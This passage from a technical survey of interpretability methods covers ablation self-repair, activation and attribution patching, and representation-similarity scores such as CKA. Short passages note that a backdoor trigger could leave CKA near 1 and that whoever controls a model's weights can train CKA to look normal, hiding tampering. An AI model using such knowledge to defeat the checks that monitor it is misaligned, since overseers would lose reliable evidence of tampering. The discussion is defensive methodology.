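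In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensates for ablated attention layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated one layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so practice with missing parts can't explain the result.

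Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the lost effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, two heads that normally suppress certain tokens accounted for 39% of the self-repair after three name-copying heads were ablated.

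Some of the repair needs no backup component. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor is S before ablation and S′ afterwards, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. They estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this number as a rough indication.

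Models can also keep most of their accuracy after losing an entire layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-token accuracy without retraining. Middle layers were the easiest to remove, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting any layer except the first made predictions only slightly worse.

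### Important components that seem unimportant

Self-repair can make ablation rank components in the wrong order. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit and the model compensates for 70% of that effect when the head is ablated, while another head has a direct effect of 0.2 and no backup. Ablating the first lowers the logit by 0.15 and ablating the second lowers it by 0.2, so the head that contributes less in normal use appears more important. An operator who used ablation results to choose which heads to monitor could overlook the first one.

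Rushing and Nanda think the problem is usually manageable, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components near the cutoff are the most likely to be misjudged. Ablation can also create activations that no input would produce, so some of the compensation may be a side effect of the test. They recommend keeping activations closer to their normal range, for example by not replacing them with zeros, because that can substantially change the length of the residual stream.

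## Activation patching and the layers that carry the effect to the output

Activation patching tests directly whether an activation matters to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed input and record the output.
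3. Run it on the perturbed input again, replacing one activation with the stored clean one.

Repeating the third pass for every layer, attention head or token position produces a map of where restoration works. The usual score is recovery:

recovery = (patched − perturbed) / (clean − perturbed)

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the perturbed one is "The Colosseum is in". The output measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the perturbed run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Recovery is negative if the patch pushes the difference below −2, further from the clean value.

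Patching also works in reverse. The researcher copies an activation from the perturbed run into the clean run and measures how much of the clean answer is lost.

### Causal tracing

The layer-by-layer maps go back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They used a method they called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added strong random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restored one clean activation at a time.

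Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, or about 0.47 of the drop. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact.

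How sharply patching localizes the effect depends on the perturbation. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with swaps between names of equal length, the clear peak around layer 16 no longer stood out. Across their settings for this task, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. They suspect that noise pushes activations outside the range the model normally handles. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) add in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the model may still give the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker, much as we would expect from an activation plateau.

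The peak is also less precise than it looks. Researchers often restore several neighbouring MLP layers together, and Zhang and Nanda found that this gives a more pronounced peak than patching each layer alone and adding up the effects.

### Only partial patches can locate anything

In a single forward pass, a transformer layer's only input is the residual stream from the previous layer. If a researcher replaces the stream after layer 5 with the clean run's stream at every token position, all later layers compute exactly what they computed in the clean run, so recovery is 1. Recovery would also be 1 for a patch after layer 2 or layer 20, so a full patch cannot distinguish one layer from another. Localizing the effect requires patching only some activations, such as those of one position, head or MLP block.

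Even a partial patch can succeed trivially. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes patching only the position from which the model reads its answer. Patching there after the last block gives a recovery of exactly 1, because no later block can bring in information from other positions. The paper uses this result to check that the procedure works. Patching one block earlier gave nearly complete recovery. This result is more informative, because the remaining block could still draw on perturbed activations at other positions.

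The layer that appears important depends on which position the researcher patches. In a 10-layer model, Garg and Beck found that patching a damaged token at layer 0 had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By the late layers, nearly all the effect was at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Attention moves the relevant information from the damaged tokens to the last token, so a researcher who patched only the damaged tokens would correctly conclude that early layers matter but miss the role of the late ones, and patching only the last token would have the opposite result.

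*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) traces how the effect of swapping names in a prompt moves from the name tokens to certain marker tokens. Restoring the markers' clean activations before layer 13 had no effect, because layers 13 to 16 copied information from the wrong names into them again. Restoring the name tokens worked only up to the same point. In one group of prompts, the markers held all the name information needed for the decision by layer 16, and restoring them at that layer or later repaired the answer. Zero recovery at an early layer therefore doesn't show that a token is unimportant, since later layers may overwrite the patch.

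A full patch is no longer trivial when the model generates a long answer, because each new token attends to the prompt at every layer. If the patch replaces the prompt's activations after layer 20, the new tokens still attend to perturbed activations in the first 20 layers, compared with only the first two if the patch is applied after layer 2. Recovery should therefore fall as the patch is applied deeper in the network, even if no layer plays a special role.

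Labiosa and colleagues patched one layer at a time and used benchmarks that include written solutions to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-14B, patches in the early and middle thirds of the network repaired 73.1% and 71.1% of failed answers, compared with 42.3% in the last third. If each patch covered the whole prompt, as their description suggests, the length of the answers could explain at least part of that drop.

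### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching clean activations into the perturbed run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Patching perturbed activations into the clean run shows which ones the model needs to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to explain why these tests can identify different components. In both circuits, component C produces the answer from components A and B, and the perturbation disrupts A and B.

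| How C works | Copy clean A into the perturbed run | Copy perturbed A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | No effect, because B is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| C needs A or B | The answer recovers | No effect, because B still works |

In the AND circuit, restoring one component at a time identifies only C, while breaking one at a time identifies all three. In the OR circuit, the results are reversed. Self-repair makes parts of real models behave like OR circuits, so breaking one component at a time can miss important ones.

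In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the perturbed prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does not restore the answer, but restoring the neuron does, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects what the head copied. A layer with high recovery therefore carries the difference that the output depends on, but an earlier layer may have created or enlarged that difference.

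Ordinary patching can also fail to distinguish a component that amplifies a signal from one that only relays it. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components can't distinguish these two arrangements. Path patching separates them by letting the patch reach only one chosen later component, which shows whether A connects directly to the output.

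### Controls, output measures and token alignment

The simplest control is a self-patch, which copies an activation back into the run it came from. If the output changes, there is a bug. A full restoration shows the highest recovery the procedure can achieve, and a random patch shows how often an arbitrary disturbance fixes the answer.

Labiosa and colleagues used the last two. They restored all layers at once and accepted a model's patching results only if this "identity patch" repaired at least 80% of the failed answers:

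| Model | Repaired by restoring all layers |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65%, unstable |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% |

If the patch restored everything, it would repair every answer, so the shortfalls suggest a problem with the procedure. In Qwen2.5-14B, early patches repaired 73.1% of the failures, but random noise repaired 20.5%, so any disturbance might have fixed some of the failures that early patches repaired.

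Random controls are especially important when there are only two possible answers, because a patch could produce the correct one just by disrupting the model enough to change its answer. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 answered TRUE to 78% of absurd statements about images. Patching in activations from runs where it had correctly answered FALSE repaired about 23% of 420 trials. Thube also patched in activations from random and mismatched runs as controls, and reports that the effects held up against them.

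The choice of output measure can also change which components appear to matter. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit could raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 27% to 73%, depending on what the rest of the model contributes. Accuracy can miss a component entirely if its contribution is too small to change the top answer. Zhang and Nanda found that probability can also miss components that make the correct answer less likely. They recommend the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, because it changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds.

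But the logit difference can rise without the correct answer becoming more likely. In the Paris and Rome example, a patch that broke the model and made the two cities equally likely would raise the difference from −2 to 0. Recovery would be 0.33, even though the patch restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

Like distance measurements, patching requires matching tokens across the two inputs. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) chose their model for *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* partly because it does not write out its reasoning before answering, which keeps the positions in a fixed template. Someone studying typos has less control and may have to discard pairs with different token counts or patch only the shared text after the typo.

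### Attribution patching, a gradient shortcut

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so mapping them for a single prompt takes 1,024 patched runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the output measure with respect to every activation. The estimate for each component is

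estimated effect = g · δ

where g is the gradient and δ is the change that the patch would make to the activation. If the logit difference rises by 0.5 per unit of activation and the patch would add 3 units, the estimated effect is 1.5.

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which is wrong on an activation plateau. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, moving the activation from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.99, but attribution patching would estimate a change of 0.07 because the slope at 0 is 0.07.

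Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the patched component itself turned out to be a poor guide. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using only the component's curvature to correct the estimate gave errors above 750%. Their own correction uses the full network:

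corrected effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. For the S-shaped curve, this raises the estimate from 0.07 to 0.39. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and correcting each one gives 0.99, which matches the true effect.

The benefit varied widely in trained models. The table gives the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. In the name task, the model has to work out which of two people receives something.

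| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

A single correction made Pythia's error worse because the patches moved the activations too far for a second-order formula. In Gemma, even five steps barely helped with factual recall, so exact patching remains necessary for that task.

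Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. They suggest treating estimates that score above 0.3 as unreliable, and the estimate on the S-shaped curve scores 4.9. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

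A few exact measurements can also improve the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so they patched a small sample of components exactly and added the sample's median error to the remaining estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time checking the largest estimates. When they averaged effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%.

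### When a conflict arises in one layer and is settled in another

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, argue that patching can attribute an effect to the wrong component even when the measurement is exact. They gave models worked examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and asked them to infer what "?" meant. One example followed a different rule from the others. In 81% of the cases where this example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from correct to wrong, the model had used the minority rule.

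They describe two groups of attention heads behind these failures. Heads in the early and middle layers attend too strongly to certain examples and bring the wrong rule into the computation. Late heads then shift their support from the correct rule toward the wrong one. If a researcher patches an early head with its clean activation, the conflict never reaches the late heads, so they have nothing to resolve. The answer recovers, and the early head appears responsible for resolving the conflict. Jiao and colleagues call such results systematic false positives.

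The early head does affect the answer, so the result is correct for a researcher looking for places where an intervention would help, but misleading for one who wants to know which heads weigh the competing rules badly. To find those heads, Jiao and colleagues measured how much each head's output directly favours the correct rule, given the conflicting evidence it actually receives. This measure excludes any influence a head has through later components.

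The paper argues the point about patching but does not compare the two methods experimentally. It does show that both groups of heads matter. Removing a few early heads improved performance by up to 11.12% in relative terms, and removing a few late heads by up to 10.33%, while removing random heads reduced it. In Qwen3-4B, however, neither removal improved performance by more than 2%.

A component can also score highly because it gathers or amplifies signals that earlier layers produced. To find the source of these signals, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copy weights instead of activations. They put one component's weights from a model trained to follow instructions into the base model, then run it on the same input. The components that helped most were in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers mainly collected and routed the signal. The method requires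 two versions of the same model, and it locates what training changed rather than where an input perturbation grows.

### The Fragile Reasoning study

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, combined patching with a measure of how much the perturbation's effect grows from layer to layer. They made one harmless change to each of 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. In 341 problems they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed how numbers were written, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". They counted an answer as flipped if the model solved the original problem but not the changed version.

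To compare the two runs inside the network, they used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's unembedding matrix to the activation h at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last:

p = softmax(W h)

The result is the set of next-token probabilities the model would give if it stopped there. Han and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the two runs had different top tokens.

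They then patched the first 60 flipped problems for each model, restoring the original activations one layer at a time and only at the tokens where the two versions differed.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped, all changes | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Answers flipped, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Answers flipped, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
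| First differing layer, flipped answers (mean) | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| First differing layer, other answers (mean) | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips repaired by patching one layer | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that failures in Llama are localized, passing through a bottleneck, while those in Mistral and Qwen spread over many pathways. They call Mistral's failures distributed and Qwen's entangled, based on whether removing attention blocks or MLP blocks repairs more answers.

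The procedure may account for part of the striking contrast in patching results. If the tokens lined up, patching every changed token before the first layer would recreate the original prompt and repair every answer. But rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" changes the order of the tokens and possibly their number, and the study reports no full-restoration control. When Labiosa and colleagues ran that control, Llama-3-8B passed, while Qwen2.5-7B and a later version of Mistral-7B failed. A 67% ceiling on recovery can't by itself explain why none of Qwen's 60 answers recovered, but it makes that result harder to interpret.

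The ablation results raise another doubt. Setting the output of one MLP block to zero repaired 29 of Qwen's 60 flipped answers, although restoring clean activations had repaired none. Removing a block adds no information about the original problem, so many of these answers may have been balanced finely enough that almost any disturbance could change them. A random patch would have tested this.

To measure growth, Han and colleagues introduced the Cascading Amplification Index (CAI):

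CAI = (number of steps where Δ increases) / (L − l₀)

Here Δ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' logit-lens probabilities at a layer. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. L is the last layer, and l₀ is the first layer at which the top tokens differ. An index of 1 means that the divergence rose at every step from one layer to the next, and 0 means that it never rose.

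| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CAI, flipped answers | 0.616 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Mean CAI, other answers | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.472 |
| AUC of CAI | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
| AUC of first differing layer | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.605 |

The index predicts flips better than chance, but weakly. At best, it ranks a randomly chosen flipped answer above a randomly chosen stable one about two times in three. In Qwen, the first differing layer is a better predictor.

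One likely reason is that the index counts upward steps and ignores their size. If the divergence goes from 0.10 to 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, the index is 1, although the total growth is only 40%. If it goes from 0.10 to 0.09, 0.08, 0.60 and 0.55, the index is 0.25, even though one layer enlarged the divergence more than sevenfold. A researcher trying to locate amplification would care most about that layer, but the index counts it the same as a rise of 0.01. The index also misses how much the gap grew in Mistral, where the average divergence for flipped answers was about 1.7 times that for stable answers at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the final layer. Some of the final gap is expected, because flipped answers are by definition ones where the output changed.

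Han and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. One method added a steering vector, the average difference between original and perturbed activations, and another retrained a few selected layers. The best results were 12.2% of flipped answers repaired in Llama (27 of 222), 7.2% in Qwen (14 of 195) and 5.2% in Mistral (16 of 305). They had predicted that Llama would have the highest repair rate because its failures were localized, but with three models that would happen by chance one time in three. Llama's 12.2% is also far below the 71.7% that patching repaired. Patching supplies the exact clean activation for each problem, while a steering vector applies the same average correction to every problem.

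## Representation similarity and what it misses

The distance curves described earlier show the distance between a clean activation and its perturbed counterpart, averaged over many pairs. A representation similarity score compares the whole set of clean activations at a layer with the matching perturbed set, to measure how much the perturbation changed the arrangement of the inputs relative to one another. If an image classifier's activations for cats are close together and far from those for ships, a high score means they roughly stay that way after the perturbation.

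### CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance

The most widely used score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table of clean activations with one row per input, and let Y hold the perturbed activations in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean from that column, the score is

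CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. It stays the same if every activation in one set rotates in the same way or grows by the same factor.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted these properties because separately trained networks can store the same information in different neurons. They trained ten identical image classifiers from different random starting weights and used each score to match layers across networks. With CKA, they matched the right layer 99.3% of the time. But a clean run and a perturbed run use the same network, so their neurons already correspond, and ignoring rotation discards information. If a perturbation applied the same 90-degree rotation to every activation, CKA would still be 1.

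*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) proposed an earlier score, singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It keeps only the directions that account for 99% of each set's variance, then finds pairs of directions, one from each set, along which the two sets correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations. Correlation does not depend on scale, so stretching the activations along one direction barely changes the score, as *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out. This is a serious drawback when looking for amplification. SVCCA also did poorly in the layer-matching test, with at most 15.1% correct.

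Procrustes distance rotates one set to bring it as close as possible to the other, then adds up the squared distances that remain. The result is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where the star marks the sum of the matrix's singular values. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021) first center both sets and scale them to the same overall size, as is usual, which gives a distance between 0 and 2. Unlike SVCCA, Procrustes distance increases when a perturbation stretches some directions more than others.

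### A shift that leaves CKA at 1

Suppose three inputs have the clean activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a perturbation adds (10, 0) to each. The perturbed activations are (11, 0), (10, 1) and (9, −1). Each activation has moved 10 units, several times the length of any clean activation. But the mean of the perturbed set is (10, 0), and subtracting it gives back the clean activations. CKA is therefore 1, and SVCCA and the centered Procrustes distance also register no change.

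A backdoor trigger could push the activation for every prompt in the same direction. Comparing activations for 1,000 prompts with and without the trigger could then give a CKA close to 1, even at a layer where the trigger had already determined the answer. A new camera that darkens every photograph, or a new instruction at the start of every prompt, could also cause a nearly uniform shift.

The score falls if only some of the inputs shift. The table gives results calculated for a very large sample in which each activation is 100 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical activation has a length of about 10. The perturbation adds the same vector, of length 10, to the activations of a randomly chosen share of the inputs.

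| Share of inputs shifted | Average distance between pairs | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.00 |

CKA is lowest when half the inputs shift, because the sample then splits into two separate groups. It is the same when 10% shift as when 90% do, so it can't show how widespread the shift is. The distance between the means of the two sets should be reported too, because in this example it rises steadily from 0 to 10 as more inputs shift.

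A uniform shift can also make a CKA profile point to the wrong layer. Because later layers are nonlinear, they may respond to the shift differently for different inputs, which changes the arrangement of the representations. CKA would then start to fall at a later layer than the one that enlarged the difference.

### A few outliers can dominate the score

Moving a single activation far enough can bring CKA close to zero while every other activation stays where it was. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that as one of n activations moves further and further away, CKA approaches

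(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

where x is that activation's original position relative to the mean, and D is roughly the number of directions over which the set spreads. For 10,000 activations with D = 100 and an x of average length, the limit is about 0.001.

In the setting of the table above, a single outlier among 10,000 activations would have to move about 40 times the typical length to halve the CKA score. Davari and colleagues also needed a large movement when they tried this on a real image classifier. A much smaller movement was enough when they shifted the activations for a whole class of images in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA quickly fell to nearly zero, even though the same linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy.

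A few extreme activations could produce a low CKA, so a low value is weaker evidence of a change in the relations between inputs than some researchers assume. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares language models trained on clean and noisy data, treats a low value as definitive evidence that these relations have fundamentally changed.

Directions with unusually high variance cause the opposite error. CKA weights each direction by its variance in one set of activations multiplied by its variance in the other. If one direction has ten times the standard deviation of each of the other 99, its weight is 10,000 times theirs. A perturbation could replace the values along all 99 with unrelated noise of the same size, and CKA would still be about 0.99. To limit this problem, Chan and colleagues removed the five highest-variance dimensions from GPT-2's activations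 before computing CKA.

### Do the scores track changes in behaviour?

Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity scores change when a representation loses useful information. They deleted principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary) from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of lowest variance. They then used a simple classifier, or probe, to predict a sentence's sentiment from what was left. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

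| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA, a relative of SVCCA, was the earliest to react but was also highly sensitive to differences that matter little. For example, it measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random seed than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

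Ding and colleagues then tested whether models with larger differences in representation also had larger differences in accuracy on unusual inputs. For 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, the rank correlation on one difficult language test was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. When the pretraining seed varied too, no measure had a correlation above 0.24 on a test of antonyms or 0.12 on a test of numbers. For image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corruption, the highest average correlation was 0.06.

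These tests compared different networks on ordinary inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about clean and perturbed runs of one network. They still suggest that Procrustes is a better default than CKA, since it performed close to the best in most tests where any score worked. A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), also checks scores against differences in models' predictions and adds groups of models built to be similar or different.

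Davari and colleagues changed a network's CKA values while keeping its behaviour almost the same. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier to keep its original outputs while making the CKA values between its layers match a chosen pattern. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. They also made the grid of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one of the altered networks, they found that retraining had pushed part of a single class away from everything else, much as their theorem suggests.

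The experiment compared layers with one another, not clean runs with perturbed ones, but it shows that someone who controls a model's weights can make CKA one of the training goals. A normal-looking value is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training history is unknown.

### Clean and adversarial images

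Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed comparison of clean and adversarial inputs in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. They computed CKA at every layer of image classifiers, counting pooling, normalization and activation functions as layers. They used a Wide ResNet with about 80 layers on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with about 120 on two subsets of ImageNet. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the ImageNet subsets.

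In the ordinary networks, CKA between clean and attacked images stayed high in the early layers, up to the first third of the network on the two ImageNet subsets, but fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that adversarially trained networks represent clean and attacked images similarly under each of several learning schemes.

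The perturbation may still be amplified in the early layers, even though CKA is high there. If a perturbation adds independent noise to the activations in the table's example, CKA is 0.9999 when the noise has 1% of a typical activation's length and 0.99 when it has 10%. This tenfold growth lowers CKA by only about 0.01, while another tenfold growth, to 100%, would lower it to 0.5. A CKA curve that stays flat and then drops sharply may therefore reflect steady growth. The relative distance between the clean and perturbed activations at each layer would show whether it does.

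High similarity did not guarantee correct answers either. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones, even though clean and attacked images produced closely matching activations in most layers. The few layers where the activations diverged, or differences too small to affect CKA much, changed many of the answers.

### Noisy speech and damaged text

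More recent studies apply CKA to everyday perturbations. In *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025) tested three models that remove noise from recordings. They mixed 824 clean recordings with 18 background noises at 41 signal-to-noise ratios, from −10 to 30 dB. For each layer, they fitted a straight line to CKA against this ratio. The line's value at 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally powerful, measures robustness, and its slope measures sensitivity.

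Of the three models, MUSE and MP-SENet became more sensitive with depth, while Demucs became less sensitive. The sharpest changes in MUSE came where shortcut connections bring information from early layers into later ones. When MUSE had random weights, its sensitivity barely changed with depth, with slopes ten to a hundred times smaller, so the pattern comes from training.

CKA cannot exceed 1, which links a layer's robustness to its sensitivity. Suppose two layers both reach 1 at 30 decibels, where there is little noise. If one scores 0.7 at 0 decibels and the other 0.4, their average slopes over that range must be 0.01 and 0.02 per decibel. The less robust layer is automatically the more sensitive one, so finding that the same layer is both adds little evidence. Amar and colleagues derive a statistic that shows when the relationship between robustness and sensitivity is informative.

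For text, Chan and colleagues found that CKA in GPT-2 generally fell as the perturbation rate rose. Character noise and typos lowered it the most, partly because of mismatched tokens. The HotFlip attack avoids this mismatch by replacing tokens one for one. At each randomly chosen position, it uses the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements and keeps the one that raises the model's prediction error most. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, HotFlip lowered CKA further than random replacements at the same positions and raised the prediction error more (11.03 compared with 8.52). CKA therefore depended on which replacements were chosen, even when the number and position of the edits were the same.

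### When a set-level score is the right instrument

A set-level score is useful for measuring drift across a large sample of traffic, where the concern is whether the model still separates its inputs in the same way. The score requires matched pairs, which the operator can sometimes make. An operator replacing a document scanner can scan the same pages on both machines, and one worried about fog can add artificial fog to stored photographs. When the model itself changes, the operator can run the same inputs through both versions. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) did this after removing connections from one transformer layer at a time, and CKA stayed high throughout the network until more than 40% of that layer's connections were gone.

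CKA assumes that matching rows come from paired inputs, but this month's requests and last month's do not form pairs. Shuffling the rows of one of two identical large samples can reduce CKA from 1 to nearly 0, even though the data has not drifted. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), which studies models that estimate a person's pulse from video, computed CKA between two different datasets but cautions that the mismatch between the inputs may dilute the signal. For unpaired traffic, shift detectors that compare the two distributions are a better choice.

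Linear CKA also needs a large sample, because its scores are too high when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 random activations, each with 4,096 independent numbers, would score about 0.80. With 100,000 activations, they would score about 0.04. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary along fewer directions, and a corrected estimator exists. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models became stable at about 10,000 images.

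A set-level score is poorly suited to studying a single rare bad input. In the table's example, CKA is still about 0.9999 when one activation in a sample of 10,000 moves by its own length. An extreme outlier could lower the score, but the score would not identify which input was responsible. Each input can get its own score if its parts are treated as the set, as Amar and colleagues do with the channels of a single recording, but this still requires a clean version of the input. If one is available, the distance between the clean and perturbed activations is a more direct measure.

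## Whether the methods point to the same layers

Labiosa and colleagues tested five language models and found that divergence, patching and repair mostly did not identify the same layers. The models attempted grade-school maths problems containing the six kinds of surface error listed earlier. For each layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between clean and perturbed activations, the share of wrong answers that patching corrected, and the benefit of a small adapter, a set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed.

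### Divergence that fades and divergence that builds up

The divergence profiles fell into two groups. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the distance was large at layer 0 and had fallen by 21–60% by the last layer, depending on the model and the type of error. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance tended to rise with depth, and at the last layer it was no more than about 5% below its initial value. Homophones were the exception, with the distance falling by 35–40% in all three models.

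The build-up was stronger in larger models. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average distance in the deepest third of the layers by the average in the shallowest third. This ratio was 1.59 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 2.90 in the 7-billion and 4.10 in the 14-billion. It was 2.08 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 5.29 in an 8-billion one. The ratio rose with size for every type of error. The Llama comparison is weaker because the two models come from different releases and each third of the smaller one contains only five or six layers.

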